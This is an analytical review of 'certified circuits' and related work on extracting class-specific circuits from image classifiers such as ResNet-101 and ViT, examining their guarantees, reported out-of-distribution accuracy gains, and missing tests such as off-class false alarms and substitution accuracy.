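In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) extract a separate circuit for each class in each kind of image, such as photographs or sketches. They compare the circuits' structure to predict which full models will generalize best to new kinds of image. Their measure doesn't require running a circuit extracted from one kind of image on another. They write that existing circuit methods leave open whether circuits are "stable, transferable, or comparable across domains".

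Żukowska and colleagues ask whether circuits can help steer a vision transformer to resist typographic attacks, in which someone deliberately adds misleading text to a picture. This tests whether a circuit is useful for changing the full model's behaviour. A circuit could be useful for that and still classify unusual photographs badly when it runs alone.

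## Keeping only components that survive resampling of the images

An ordinary circuit can include a channel because of just a few photographs in the discovery set. Anani and colleagues tried to remove such channels by repeating the selection on many random subsets of the photographs and keeping only the channels that were selected almost every time. They call the result a certified circuit. On ResNet-101 with relevance scoring, certified circuits scored 95% on ordinary ImageNet and 94% on ImageNet-A, compared with 83% and 60% for ordinary circuits. The gains were much smaller with the other two scorers and nearly vanished in a vision transformer. A theorem about certified circuits covers which channels the method selects, but not how accurate the circuits are on shifted photographs.

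### How certification works

The method can wrap around any procedure for selecting a circuit. For the main vision experiments, it had five steps.

1. Take the 50 photographs of a class and delete each one independently with probability $p$. At $p = 0.6$, about 20 photographs remain.
2. Run the ordinary selection on what remains, scoring every channel and keeping the top fraction in each layer.
3. Do this 1,000 times with fresh random deletions, and count how many of the runs select each channel.
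4. Certify a channel as "in" if its probability of selection is above a threshold $t$, and as "out" if its probability of rejection is above $t$. The threshold was 0.95.
5. Abstain on every other channel. The certified circuit contains only the channels certified as in.

The probabilities in step 4 are unknown, so the counts must give strong evidence that a channel's probability exceeds the threshold. Anani and colleagues first use a separate batch of runs to guess whether each channel is in or out, then test that guess on the 1,000 runs. ResNet-101 has 3,840 candidate channels, and with that many tests some would go wrong by chance, so they correct for this by requiring a channel to appear in at least 982 of the 1,000 runs. The chance that a class's circuit contains any wrongly certified channel is then at most 0.1%.

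The repetition adds little computing time. A channel's relevance on one photograph doesn't depend on the other photographs, so a computer can calculate it once per photograph and then average the saved values over each random subset. Finding one certified circuit took 2.4 seconds on a desktop machine, compared with 1.0 seconds for an ordinary circuit. Without reusing the saved values, it would have taken about 17 minutes.

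The toy crocodile classifier shows what this procedure removes. The water channel activates weakly on the first two of the three discovery photographs (1 and 1) but very strongly on the third (10). Suppose a researcher scores the six channels by mean activation and keeps three.

| Photographs left after deletion | Mean activation of water | Channels selected |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, or both | 1 | Brightness, scales, teeth |
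| 3 only | 10 | Water, brightness, scales |
| 3 and one other | 5.5 | Brightness, water, scales |
| All three | 4 | Brightness, scales, water |

Each run includes water if the third photograph remains in the sample and teeth otherwise. At $p = 0.6$, excluding runs in which every photograph is dropped, water appears in 51% of runs and teeth in 49%. Both are far below 95%, so the method abstains on them. It certifies brightness and scales, which appear in every run.

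Dropping water looks sensible, because only one photograph had put it in the circuit. But the method has also dropped the useful teeth channel and kept brightness, which has no effect on either label. On the close-up of open jaws, where no scales are visible, the certified circuit gives both labels a score of zero. Relevance scoring selects scales, teeth and water on every subset, so with that scorer the method would certify all three. Certification finds the channels that a given scorer selects consistently, but whether those channels are useful still depends on the scorer.

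### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns small changes to the discovery set. An edit means adding, deleting or replacing one photograph. If the method certifies a channel as in or out, that decision holds for every discovery set within $r$ edits of the original, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - t)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. The formula comes from *RS-Del* (2023), which introduced a way to certify classifiers of sequences by randomly deleting parts of the input. A certificate of radius $r$ means that no change of up to $r$ edits to the sequence can change the predicted class. Anani and colleagues treat the discovery set as the sequence, and "in" or "out" as the class predicted for each channel.

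With $t = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, the fraction is $\log 0.55 / \log 0.6 \approx 1.17$, so $r = 1$ and the guarantee covers one edit.

The reason is easy to see if someone replaces one photograph. In 60% of runs, the random deletion removes the replaced photograph, and those runs go exactly as they would have gone before. Only the other 40% can change. A channel that got into 95% of the runs must therefore still get into at least 55%, which is a majority. With two replaced photographs, both disappear in only $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of runs, so 64% can change, and the channel might be left with only 31%. In general, the majority is safe as long as

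$$t - (1 - p^r) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and solving this for $r$ gives the formula above.

As $t$ approaches 1, the fraction rises only to $\log 0.5 / \log 0.6 \approx 1.36$, so no threshold can guarantee more than one edit at $p = 0.6$. Covering two edits requires deleting more photographs. At $t = 0.95$, $p$ would have to be at least 0.742, which leaves an average of about 13 of the 50 photographs per run.

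The proof establishes only that a certified channel keeps its majority under a bounded number of edits. This is weaker than the guarantee Anani and colleagues describe in a plain-language summary for the ICML conference, that the selected circuit "will not change" under such edits. A channel that falls from 95% to 55% of runs keeps its majority, but a researcher who repeated the whole procedure on the edited photographs would abstain on it and leave it out of the circuit. The theorem doesn't cover abstained channels, so some of them could also enter the circuit after an edit. The certified circuit can therefore change after a single edit, although no channel certified as part of the circuit can become certified as outside it.

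One edit changes only 2% of a 50-photograph discovery set. Replacing the whole set with photographs from ImageNet-A would take 50 edits.

More importantly, the accuracy tests run a fixed circuit on shifted photographs without editing the discovery set. The theorem doesn't cover how a fixed circuit classifies new photographs, so the accuracy of certified circuits on shifted photographs is purely an experimental finding. The theorem would still hold for a circuit that misclassified every image in ImageNet-A. If every dog in the discovery set stood on grass, every random subset would show grass too, and the method could certify a channel that detects grass.

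### Certified scores on ordinary and shifted photographs

The table gives the highest accuracy on ResNet-101 over all circuit sizes. The numbers in brackets are the certified circuits' sizes, measured as the fraction of channels left after abstention, averaged across layers.

| | Ordinary, relevance | Certified, relevance | Certified, activation | Certified, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83% | 95% (0.336) | 82% (0.502) | 82% (0.585) |
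| ImageNet-C (blur) | 72% | 92% (0.416) | 71% (0.502) | 69% (0.585) |
| OOD-CV | 73% | 93% (0.269) | 54% (0.268) | 46% (0.394) |
| ImageNet-A | 60% | 94% (0.342) | 36% (0.330) | 28% (0.588) |
| ImageNet-O | 93% | 98% (0.417) | 90% (0.492) | 89% (0.581) |

With relevance scoring, certification improved accuracy on every set while making the circuits smaller. The best certified circuits on ImageNet had 52% fewer channels than the best ordinary ones, and the reduction on the shifted sets was between 15% and 41%. In tests that paired the two circuits for each class, the accuracy gains were significant at $p < 0.001$ everywhere except OOD-CV. There the result was $p < 0.05$, which is about as much as one could hope for from six classes. (These $p$s are the usual measure of statistical significance, not the deletion probability.)

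The gains are also too large to come from circuit size alone. Ordinary relevance circuits reached at most 60% on ImageNet-A at any size tested, including sizes above and below that of the best certified circuits. The remaining 34-point gap between the two must come from which channels remain or how they are spread across the layers.

Choosing the circuit size is also easier for certified relevance circuits. Unlike the best ordinary circuits, the best certified ones are almost the same size on ImageNet and ImageNet-A, 0.336 and 0.342. Someone who chose the size using ordinary photographs would therefore probably have got close to the full 94%. In an earlier version of the paper, certified relevance circuits peaked at 0.34 on ImageNet, OOD-CV, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, and scored between 93% and 96% on all four. The later version gives different best sizes for OOD-CV and blur but similar accuracies,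 which suggests that accuracy changes fairly little with size near the peak.

With rank scoring, the certified circuits have an average size of 0.585 on both ImageNet and its blurred copies, 0.588 on ImageNet-A and 0.581 on ImageNet-O. These averages are so close that they probably come from the same setting. A circuit's size doesn't depend on the photographs used to test it, so the averages should be identical if the classes were the same. The slight differences support the suspicion that the ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O scores cover partly different classes from the ImageNet score. This matters less for certified relevance circuits than for ordinary ones, because the certified ones score above 90% on every set.

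The 94% on ImageNet-A is more impressive than the 95% on ImageNet, which was still measured on the photographs used to find the circuit, whereas the ImageNet-A figure was not. But at least 87 of the 94 points on ImageNet-A must come from photographs that the full model gets wrong.

### The headline gain and how it changed

The paper's abstract reports "up to 56% higher accuracy", which is a relative gain. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 60% to 94%, which is 34 percentage points, or about 56% of the starting score before rounding. Accuracy rose by 20 points on both OOD-CV and blurred ImageNet, a relative gain of 28%, and by 12 points on ordinary ImageNet, a relative gain of 14%. The abstract's figure of "up to 80% fewer components" comes from a language task. The largest reduction in the vision experiments was 52%.

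The February 2026 preprint had claimed a gain of up to 91%. The most likely explanation for the drop is that the headline figure now comes from a different scorer. In the results table of an earlier version, activation circuits on ImageNet-A had the largest relative gain, 89% (from 20% to 37%), which is close to the claimed 91%. Relevance circuits gained 51% on the same set (from 62% to 94%).

In the later version, the activation circuits improve from 20% to 36%, a relative gain of 84%, and the relevance circuits improve from 60% to 94%, a relative gain of 56%, which is the new headline figure. The results for relevance, the default scorer, therefore barely changed between versions and if anything improved slightly. The new headline figure isn't the largest relative gain in the paper, but it is a better summary than the 84% gain, because the activation circuits started with a very poor score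 and still score poorly.

The rank results changed much more. In the earlier version, certification seemed to raise the accuracy of rank circuits on ImageNet by more than 30 points, to 83%. In the later version, the gain is one point, because the ordinary circuits are now almost as accurate. Most of the apparent benefit must have come from whatever had lowered the ordinary circuits' accuracy in the earlier version.

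The later version also describes the guarantee more modestly, giving one or more edits as an example of a meaningful radius where the earlier version gave five or more. Anani and colleagues also added the experiments on a vision transformer and a language model. Their revised results tables omit each circuit's accuracy on images of other classes, which the earlier table included.

### Other scorers and networks

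Certified rank circuits are the best evidence that stability doesn't ensure transfer. Their accuracy falls from 82% on ImageNet to 28% on ImageNet-A. They are nearly the same size on both datasets, so the choice of size hardly affects the comparison. They have the same guarantee as the relevance circuits, with the same threshold, deletion probability and radius.

Certification still raised the accuracy of rank circuits on ImageNet-A from 24% to 28% ($p < 0.001$), but their two-point gain on OOD-CV was not statistically significant. Their sizes changed little on the hardest sets, falling from 0.600 to 0.588 on ImageNet-A. Activation circuits gained more accuracy, rising from 20% to 36% on ImageNet-A and from 36% to 54% on OOD-CV. Even after certification, they were well below ordinary relevance circuits on both sets, so a researcher who could make only one improvement to an activation circuit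 should switch to relevance scoring.

Certification made almost no difference to accuracy on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, even with relevance scoring. The peak scores of certified and ordinary circuits differed by no more than about two percentage points on all five test sets. The largest gains were again on ImageNet-A and OOD-CV, where the certified circuits were also substantially smaller. This makes it hard to argue that unstable components generally stop circuits from transferring. If they did, removing them from the transformer should have helped more, unless the ordinary circuits had little room to improve.

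Both kinds of circuit performed best at small sizes in the transformer, where they contained only the highest-scoring components, so certification may have had fewer doubtful ones to remove. In ResNet-101, the ordinary relevance circuits needed 40% to 70% of the channels to perform best, and they may have included harmful ones. This explanation is consistent with the circuit sizes, but nobody has tested it directly.

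Experiments on the language model GPT-2 Small support the same conclusion. The components here are 32,491 connections between parts of the network. On ordinary prompts, ordinary circuits already scored 100% on all three tasks, so certification could only make them smaller, and it shrank them by 38% to 75%. On shifted prompts, ordinary circuits were already within one percentage point of perfect accuracy on two of the tasks. In the third task, the model had to finish a sentence with the correct one of two names after a distracting clause, and certification raised accuracy from 85% to 91%.

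That six-point gain is six more correct answers out of 100 prompts. For each result, Anani and colleagues also picked whichever of nine certification settings gave the highest accuracy, then reported that accuracy, while the ordinary circuits had no such settings to choose from. The gain may be real, but this is weak evidence for it. The evidence that the circuits are smaller is stronger, since a reduction of 75% or 80% is too large to come from picking the best of nine similar settings.

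### Majority voting as a control

Certification averages over many random subsets and requires near-unanimity among them. To test whether averaging alone was enough, Anani and colleagues ran the same 1,000 selections but kept every channel that appeared in more than half of them. This majority vote improved on ordinary circuits, but certified circuits outperformed it by a wide margin on all five test sets, especially OOD-CV and ImageNet-A.

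Averaging could help because a single extreme photograph, like the one that lifted the water channel, has less influence on the vote when many of the random subsets leave it out. The strict threshold then removes channels with a clear majority below 95%. Anani and colleagues believe these are the most likely to be spurious, and support this with pictures of what the abstained channels respond to.

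This control rules out simple averaging, but certification could also improve accuracy partly by changing the share of channels kept in each layer. An ordinary circuit keeps the same fraction of every layer, while a certified circuit can keep different fractions because the method may abstain on many channels in one layer and few in another. This could help if ResNet-101 works better with more channels in some layers than in others. Anani and colleagues suggest that setting a separate fraction for each layer might produce better circuits.

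A researcher could test this by building ordinary circuits with the same number of channels in each layer as the certified ones. If these also scored around 90% on ImageNet-A, the balance between layers would explain most of the gain. If they stayed near 60%, the instability of the removed channels would be a much more convincing explanation.

### Larger radii need more photographs

Covering more edits requires deleting more photographs, and a set of 50 soon runs out. At $t = 0.95$, a radius of 11 requires $p$ of about 0.95, which leaves an average of two or three photographs per run. A radius of 59 requires $p$ of about 0.99, which would leave no photographs in around 60% of the runs.

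Anani and colleagues tested radii of 1, 3, 11 and 59 with discovery sets of 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 photographs per class. With 50 photographs per class, accuracy was noticeably worse at the two largest radii. With 1,000, certified circuits were more accurate than ordinary ones on every test set, even at a radius of 59.

In another experiment, they held the circuit size setting at 0.60 and increased the radius. With 50 photographs, accuracy fell sharply beyond a radius of about three, and the method abstained on 50–75% of the channels. With 100 photographs, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary circuits up to a radius of five. With 500, accuracy was stable up to 11, the largest radius tested here, and the method abstained on fewer than 30% of the channels.

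The larger guarantees are less impressive as a share of the data. A radius of 11 with 500 photographs covers changes to 2.2% of the set, hardly more than the 2% covered by one edit in 50. A radius of 59 with 1,000 photographs covers 5.9%, which is a real improvement. But all of these guarantees apply only when nearly the whole discovery set stays the same, so they would protect a researcher against a few mislabelled or odd photographs but wouldn't help if someone else collected a completely new set.

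The need for more photographs is also a practical limit. ImageNet has plenty for each class, but someone auditing a classifier for a rare disease or an unusual kind of vehicle may struggle to find even 50. They could still certify a circuit against one edit, or accept a larger radius and risk losing channels that the class needs.

### Certifying a circuit against changes to the image

A different kind of guarantee covers changes to the photograph that a circuit receives. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify that a circuit gives nearly the same output as its full model over a whole region of possible images. The region consists of every image within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of a chosen example. For full-model output $f_G$ and circuit output $f_C$, the requirement is

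$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \leq \delta \quad \text{for every image } z \text{ in the region}$$

where $\delta$ is the largest difference allowed and the components outside the circuit have fixed values, such as zero.

Hadad and colleagues prove that the circuit's outputs differ from the full model's by at most $\delta$ for every image in the region. Testing random images couldn't prove this, because the region contains infinitely many. They join the full model and the circuit into one larger network that sends the same image to both, then bound the difference with a verifier, a program that computes mathematical bounds on a network's outputs. In their experiments, even tiny changes to the image could make circuits chosen by sampling disagree with the full model.

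They can also certify a circuit against changes to the values that replace the missing components. Setting these to zero is somewhat arbitrary, since a channel may never be zero when the full model runs. Their second guarantee covers every combination of values the missing components could take as the full model processes images from a region. This addresses a weakness of the experiments on ResNet-101, which used only zeros.

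Hadad and colleagues search for circuits as well as certifying them, although Anani and colleagues describe the work as certifying a fixed circuit. The guarantee does apply to one particular circuit. To find it, the search starts with the full model and tries removing one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove the guarantee. A more thorough version repeats this until no single component can be removed. The number of proofs then grows with the square of the number of components, and each proof takes a lot of computation. According to Anani and colleagues, this restricts the method to small networks and datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs). Random deletion scales to ResNet-101 because it only has to rerun the selection.

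The two guarantees also differ in whether a circuit must agree with its full model. Hadad and colleagues certify faithfulness, so if $\delta$ is small enough, a certified circuit must repeat the full model's mistakes within the region. A circuit that scores 94% on photographs where its full model scores 7% would fail this requirement on most of them. The theorem of Anani and colleagues includes no comparison between the circuit's output and the full model's, so their circuits can satisfy it while giving completely different answers from the full model.

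Neither guarantee extends to photographs like those in ImageNet-A. Hadad and colleagues cover small changes to images they already have, and a photograph of a crocodile in a new setting differs much more than that from every photograph used in discovery.

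## What the circuit accuracy score leaves out

The full ResNet-101 classifies 7% of ImageNet-A images correctly, while its certified circuits classify 94% correctly. Anani and colleagues changed no weights, so removing channels must account for the whole difference. The removed channels may have carried misleading evidence, such as a response to the cliff-like background behind an alligator, and without them the network can use good evidence it already had. Or they may have carried the evidence for other classes, in which case the circuit predicts the target class almost regardless of what the photograph shows.

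Either effect could raise circuit accuracy to 94%, but only the first would mean that the circuit is good at recognising its class.

### A perfect score for a constant answer

Circuit accuracy tests the crocodile circuit only on crocodiles, never on herons. A network that ignored its input and always answered "crocodile" would score 100%, and a hundred such networks, one per class, would have a circuit accuracy of 100% on every test set. (The 1% limit on empty circuits doesn't prevent this, because an empty circuit is the same network for every class.)

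Circuit accuracy measures recall, the share of crocodile images that the circuit identifies. It leaves out precision, the share of images the circuit calls "crocodile" that really show one. Statisticians usually report the two together, and *Routing the Lottery* (2026), which assigns a separate subnetwork to each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, evaluates its subnetworks on both.

In the toy classifier, the same change can produce both a correct answer and a false alarm. Its relevance circuit for crocodiles keeps scales, teeth and water, and certification would keep the same three. The table covers the earlier photograph of a crocodile beside a wading bird and a new one of a heron on a log with rough bark. The heron photograph has scales at 2, teeth at 0, water at 1, brightness at 6, feathers at 5 and wheels at 0. Each cell gives the crocodile score, the heron score and the answer.

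| | Crocodile beside wading bird | Heron on rough log |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 16 and 23, heron | 7 and 17, heron |
| Crocodile circuit | 16 and 8, crocodile | 7 and 2, crocodile |
| Full model with 8 added to the crocodile score | 24 and 23, crocodile | 15 and 17, heron |

Removing the feathers channel from the full model lowers the heron score by 15 points in each photograph and leaves the crocodile scores unchanged. This corrects the answer for the first photograph but makes the answer for the second one wrong. Circuit accuracy counts only the first photograph, so it rises from 0% to 100%.

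Even the much cruder change in the last row makes the full model classify both photographs correctly. A fair comparison would therefore give the full model a bonus for the target class too, set so that both networks produce the same number of false alarms. If the circuit still recognized more crocodiles, removing channels would have done something a bonus couldn't.

### A ceiling on agreement with the full model

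The published accuracies limit how often a circuit can agree with its full model. Suppose the full model has accuracy $a$ and the circuit has accuracy $b$ on the same photographs. Whenever exactly one of them is right, their answers differ. This must happen on at least $|a - b|$ of the photographs, so

$$\text{agreement} \leq 1 - |a - b|$$

On 100 typical ImageNet-A photographs, the full model is right on 7 and the certified circuits are right on 94. The two can therefore give the same label on at most 13 photographs. This happens if the circuits are right on all 7 that the full model gets right, and the full model gives the same wrong labels as the circuits on the 6 that the circuits miss.

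| | Ceiling for ordinary relevance circuits | Ceiling for certified relevance circuits |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95% | 83% |
| ImageNet-C (blur) | 85% | 65% |
| OOD-CV | 47% | 27% |
| ImageNet-A | 47% | 13% |
| ImageNet-O | 88% | 83% |

Certification raises the circuits' accuracy further above the full model's, which lowers the maximum possible agreement between them on every image set. Even on the ordinary photographs used to find them, certified circuits must disagree with the full model at least 17% of the time. The actual agreement could be much lower than the maximum, but Anani and colleagues don't report it.

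The certified circuits may be sufficient on ImageNet-A, but they can't be faithful, because their predictions differ from the full model's on at least 87% of the photographs.

One defence is that Anani and colleagues set out to measure sufficiency, not faithfulness. That may suit researchers who want to know whether a ResNet has features for alligators that still work in odd lighting, and who don't mind that other channels usually outweigh those features.

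The paper describes a circuit as sufficient if it preserves the model's predictions, but nearly all of those predictions are wrong on ImageNet-A. To explain why the model classified a swimming alligator as a cliff, an auditor also needs the channels that led to "cliff", and a circuit that predicts "alligator" may well have lost them.

### What the published scores suggest

The certified relevance circuits score between 92% and 98% on all five test sets, while the full model's accuracy ranges from 7% to 81%. Recognition normally gets worse on harder photographs, but a circuit that favoured its class whatever the image showed would score about the same on every set, as these circuits do. A robust circuit would also have steady scores, so these results only suggest such a bias.

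ImageNet-O may unintentionally test the circuits on images of other classes. If, as seems likely, its labels come from its folder names, none of its photographs show the target class. Yet the certified circuits classify 98% of them as the target, compared with 81% for the full model. Hendrycks and colleagues chose these photographs because a ResNet-50 confused them with the target, so the rate could be far lower on typical photographs of other things. But an increase in false positives is what one would expect if pruning had lowered the scores of competing classes.

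Only the circuits scored by relevance do well on ImageNet-A, so removing channels isn't enough to give the target class the highest score. However, a channel that raises the crocodile score on every picture, with or without a crocodile, would have high relevance in every random subset of the discovery set, so certification would keep it. The procedure could not reveal this problem because the discovery set contains only pictures of crocodiles.

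The language experiments give some support to the idea that pruning removes misleading evidence. The right answer there changes from prompt to prompt, so a circuit can't succeed by always giving the same one. On the hardest shifted task, both kinds of circuit were still more accurate than the full GPT-2 Small, which scored 79%. Pruning can apparently correct some errors even when the answer isn't known beforehand. But in all four examples that Anani and colleagues print for the two tasks with names, the answer is the person mentioned first, so a circuit might get some answers right by copying the first name.

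Weaker competition probably explains a good part of the 87-point gain on ImageNet-A. If the gain came entirely from better recognition, ResNet-101 would have to contain nearly all the information needed to classify these photographs, yet DeiT-base, a transformer trained on the same data, classifies only 28% of them correctly. This comparison isn't decisive, because an intact transformer may also contain useful information that doesn't affect its output.

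### Tests that could settle the question

The simplest test is to run each circuit on photographs of other classes and count how often it predicts its own class. ImageNet-A already contains the photographs needed, since every picture of a dragonfly can test the circuits for the other 199 classes. If the alligator circuit labels 94% of alligators correctly, that shows it can distinguish them as long as it rarely labels anything else an alligator, but the score means very little if it also labels most dragonflies as alligators.

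A second test would compare each circuit with random circuits with the same number of channels in each layer. This would show how much accuracy comes from removing channels in general. It wouldn't rule out a bias towards the target, because we wouldn't expect random channels to favour any particular class. Running the heron circuit on crocodiles would also help, since a circuit specific to herons should do badly on them.

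The most demanding test would withhold the label. A researcher would run every class's circuit on each photograph and choose the class whose circuit gave its own class the highest score. A circuit's bias towards its own class would no longer give it an advantage, because every circuit would have that bias. In the toy classifier, a relevance circuit for herons would keep water and feathers. On the photograph of the crocodile beside the wading bird, it would score heron at 23, above the crocodile circuit's 16. On the heron photograph, the scores would be 17 and 7. Both photographs would be classified as heron, as they are by the full model, so the circuit's apparent gain would disappear. In a deep network, the circuits' scores might first need adjusting to a common scale.

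*Towards Disentangling Information Paths with Coded ResNeXt* (2022) describes a network whose parallel parts each specialise in certain classes. The network's accuracy rises when researchers remove the parts that aren't assigned to the image's class, but the paper calls this higher accuracy "not actually achievable" because researchers must already know the class to choose which parts to remove.

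The current version of *Certified Circuits* reports none of these three tests. The earlier version reports off-class accuracies, which are related but don't directly measure false alarms. If a crocodile circuit misclassifies a heron, its output may be "crocodile" or "stork", and both count as the same error in the accuracy score.

### Tests of this kind on ordinary photographs

Off-target tests date back to at least 2022, when Hamblin and colleagues studied an AlexNet channel that responds to both terriers and metal cylinders. They pruned one circuit to preserve the channel's response to terriers and another to preserve its response to cylinders, then ran each circuit on the other kind of image.

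Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, applied several of the missing checks to DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. For each class, an optimiser switched the network's 74,160 nodes on or off to find a small set that reproduced the full model's decision on whether an image belonged to the class. Zhang then tested each circuit on 50 photographs of the class and 50 of other classes.

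The measure was Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement between the circuit and the full model, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if their outputs were unrelated. Suppose the full model outputs "alligator" for 45 of the 100 photographs. A network that always outputs "alligator" agrees with it on those 45, which is the level expected by chance, so its kappa is zero even though its circuit accuracy would be 100%.

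The circuits for the original model had an average kappa of 0.78. Across that model and its pruned versions, circuits agreed with their full models on 89–90% of images, compared with at most 68% for random circuits of the same size. Vision circuits can therefore pass both an off-class test and a random control. But the search that found these circuits rewarded agreement with the full model on both kinds of photograph, and Zhang did not test the circuits under distribution shift.

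Another of Zhang's experiments shows how badly a test on one class can mislead. Zhang set 70% of the transformer's weights to zero, then restored a few percent of them to help a particular class. In one version, Zhang chose these weights by using gradients to estimate how much each would help. The share of photographs of other classes that the resulting networks labelled as the target class rose by 60 to 88 percentage points.

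On the target class's own photographs, however, these weights often did better than weights from the class's circuit. Zhang measured how much of the class's lost log-probability each set restored, and the circuit's weights restored more in only 23 to 48 of the 100 classes, depending on the variant. Someone who looked only at the target class would usually have preferred a network that had become nearly useless for everything else. Three other ways of choosing weights for a class caused almost no extra false alarms, so selecting for one class doesn't always have this effect.

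Zhang also trained circuits to label images of an unrelated class as the target class. An alligator circuit, for instance, would label pianos as alligators. These circuits reached 92.9% accuracy on new images using 19% of the nodes, so the search had found a subnetwork that could do something the full model doesn't do. The circuits of Anani and colleagues are less likely to have this problem, because ranking channels leaves little room to fit a new rule. But Zhang's result shows why accuracy alone can't establish that a model uses a circuit.

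### Circuit substitution accuracy

It is possible to score a circuit without weakening its rivals. Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, did this for all 1,000 classes in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Their measure, circuit substitution accuracy, works as follows:

1. Run the full model on an image and record its scores for all 1,000 classes.
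2. Run the circuit on the same image and keep only its score for the target class.
3. Put that score in place of the full model's score for the target, leaving the other 999 unchanged.
4. See which class now has the highest score.

The measure also subtracts false alarms. For a target class $c$,

$$\mathrm{CSA} = P(\text{answer } c \mid \text{image shows } c) - P(\text{answer } c \mid \text{image shows another class})$$

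A network that always answers $c$ scores $1 - 1 = 0$.

Pruning can shift the target's score up or down on every image, so Andrade and Konkle add whichever constant gives the highest CSA. They fit this constant and the circuit's size on 20 photographs per class, then test the circuit on 30 new ones. The circuits scored 47.5% with about 45% of the connections removed on average, compared with 52.3% for the full model.

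These circuits don't outperform their full model, but that isn't evidence against the gains in ResNet-101, because Andrade and Konkle pruned until performance had fallen by a small allowed amount. They also used a different network and removed connections rather than channels.

In the toy classifier, substitution without a constant gives the same scores as the full model: 16 for crocodile and 23 for heron on the crocodile photograph, and 7 and 17 on the heron photograph. The circuit no longer identifies the crocodile correctly, but it also no longer mistakes the heron for a crocodile, because both results came from lowering the heron score. A constant of 8 would then get both photographs right, as it did for the full model. To find out what the circuit itself contributes, a researcher should therefore fit a constant for the full model as well.

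Substitution would be a good test for the certified circuits on ImageNet-A. The other classes would keep all their evidence, so a circuit could beat the full model only by producing a better score for its own class. If a large gain remained under substitution, with few false alarms, that would be strong evidence that pruning had removed misleading evidence. If the gain disappeared, the natural explanation would be that pruning had weakened competition from the other classes.

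### What replaces the missing components

Circuit accuracy also depends on what replaces the components outside the circuit. Common alternatives to setting them to zero are mean ablation, which uses each component's average value over many images, and resample ablation, which uses its value on some other image.

The value that replaces a channel outside the circuit can change the circuit's answers. Suppose the feathers channel in the toy classifier averages 2 over a large mixed collection of photographs. If the crocodile circuit uses that average instead of zero, crocodile scores 16 and heron 14 on the first photograph, while heron scores 8 and crocodile 7 on the second. The same three channels now classify both photographs correctly, because zeroing had removed even the modest support that heron would receive on an average image.

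The effect also appears in real vision circuits. Zhang's circuits for the original transformer contained about 15% of the nodes under mean ablation and about 20% under resample ablation, although the second figure covers only 20 classes. Transformers add a further complication because their normalisation layers rescale the incoming signal, which amplifies the remaining nodes when most are missing. When Zhang fixed the scale at the full model's level, circuits trained on the correct labels lost 22.6 points of accuracy. The ViT-B/16 that Anani and colleagues tested also rescales each image in this way, but ResNet-101 doesn't.

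Researchers first documented many of these problems in language models. Anani and colleagues cite two papers from 2024. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, found that common faithfulness scores change with how researchers run the evaluation. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, by Friedman and colleagues, found that explanations can look faithful on the data used to find them and then fail on other data.

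Averages can also hide failures on individual inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the inputs on which three well-known language-model circuits differed most from their full models. It compared probability distributions over the next word, so ranking the right word first wasn't enough for a circuit to match its model. Two of the three circuits diverged from their full models even on harmless inputs from the task they were supposed to explain.

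Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether language-model circuits are specific to their tasks. They zeroed a task's own circuit, then the circuits for five other tasks, and compared how much accuracy fell. For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the large units that make up a transformer), zeroing the task's own circuit lowered accuracy only slightly more than zeroing the others, by 0.7 percentage points with one discovery method and 5.4 with another. On most tasks, zeroing the circuits did more damage than zeroing random sets of the same size, so a random control alone would have made the circuits look more task-specific than they were. The conclusions also held under mean ablation.

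Li and Subramani found much more specific circuits when they used individual neurons. The channels in ResNet-101 are closer in scale to neurons than to whole blocks, so its circuits may be specific too. But Li and Subramani measured the damage from removing a circuit, whereas circuit accuracy measures what a circuit can do alone, so the vision circuits still have to be tested on classes other than their own.

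## Pruned networks and out-of-distribution detectors

Circuit accuracy doesn't fall when a crocodile circuit also labels herons as crocodiles. Two other lines of research do measure this kind of error. Engineers who prune a whole classifier keep one reduced network for all its classes, so a cut that makes it label herons as crocodiles lowers its accuracy on herons. Researchers who build out-of-distribution detectors keep the connections that matter most for known classes, then count how often the reduced network accepts a picture of something else as one of those classes. Both groups, like researchers who look for circuits, usually use only ordinary images to choose what to keep.

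### Pruned ImageNet classifiers on shifted photographs

Engineers prune networks to make them smaller and faster, often with only a tiny loss of ordinary accuracy. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for harm that doesn't show up in average accuracy. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet and gradually set the weights closest to zero to exactly zero while continuing to train the others. They tested the networks on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, averaging the ImageNet-C results over severity levels.

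| Weights removed | ImageNet | Defocus blur | Impulse noise | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 49.8% | 42.2% | 0.89% |
| 70% | 75.0% | 47.5% | 37.9% | 0.51% |
| 90% | 72.6% | 44.7% | 25.3% | 0.36% |

With 90% of its weights removed, the network lost about 5% of its accuracy on ordinary photographs, 10% under blur, 40% under impulse noise (scattered pixels with extreme values) and 60% on ImageNet-A. The class circuits from ResNet-101, by contrast, were more accurate than their full model on both blurred photographs and ImageNet-A.

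The 60% loss on ImageNet-A is small in absolute terms. Out of 7,500 photographs, the unpruned networks classified about 67 correctly and the most heavily pruned ones about 27, a difference of around 40. The effect is probably real, because accuracy fell at every level of pruning tested.

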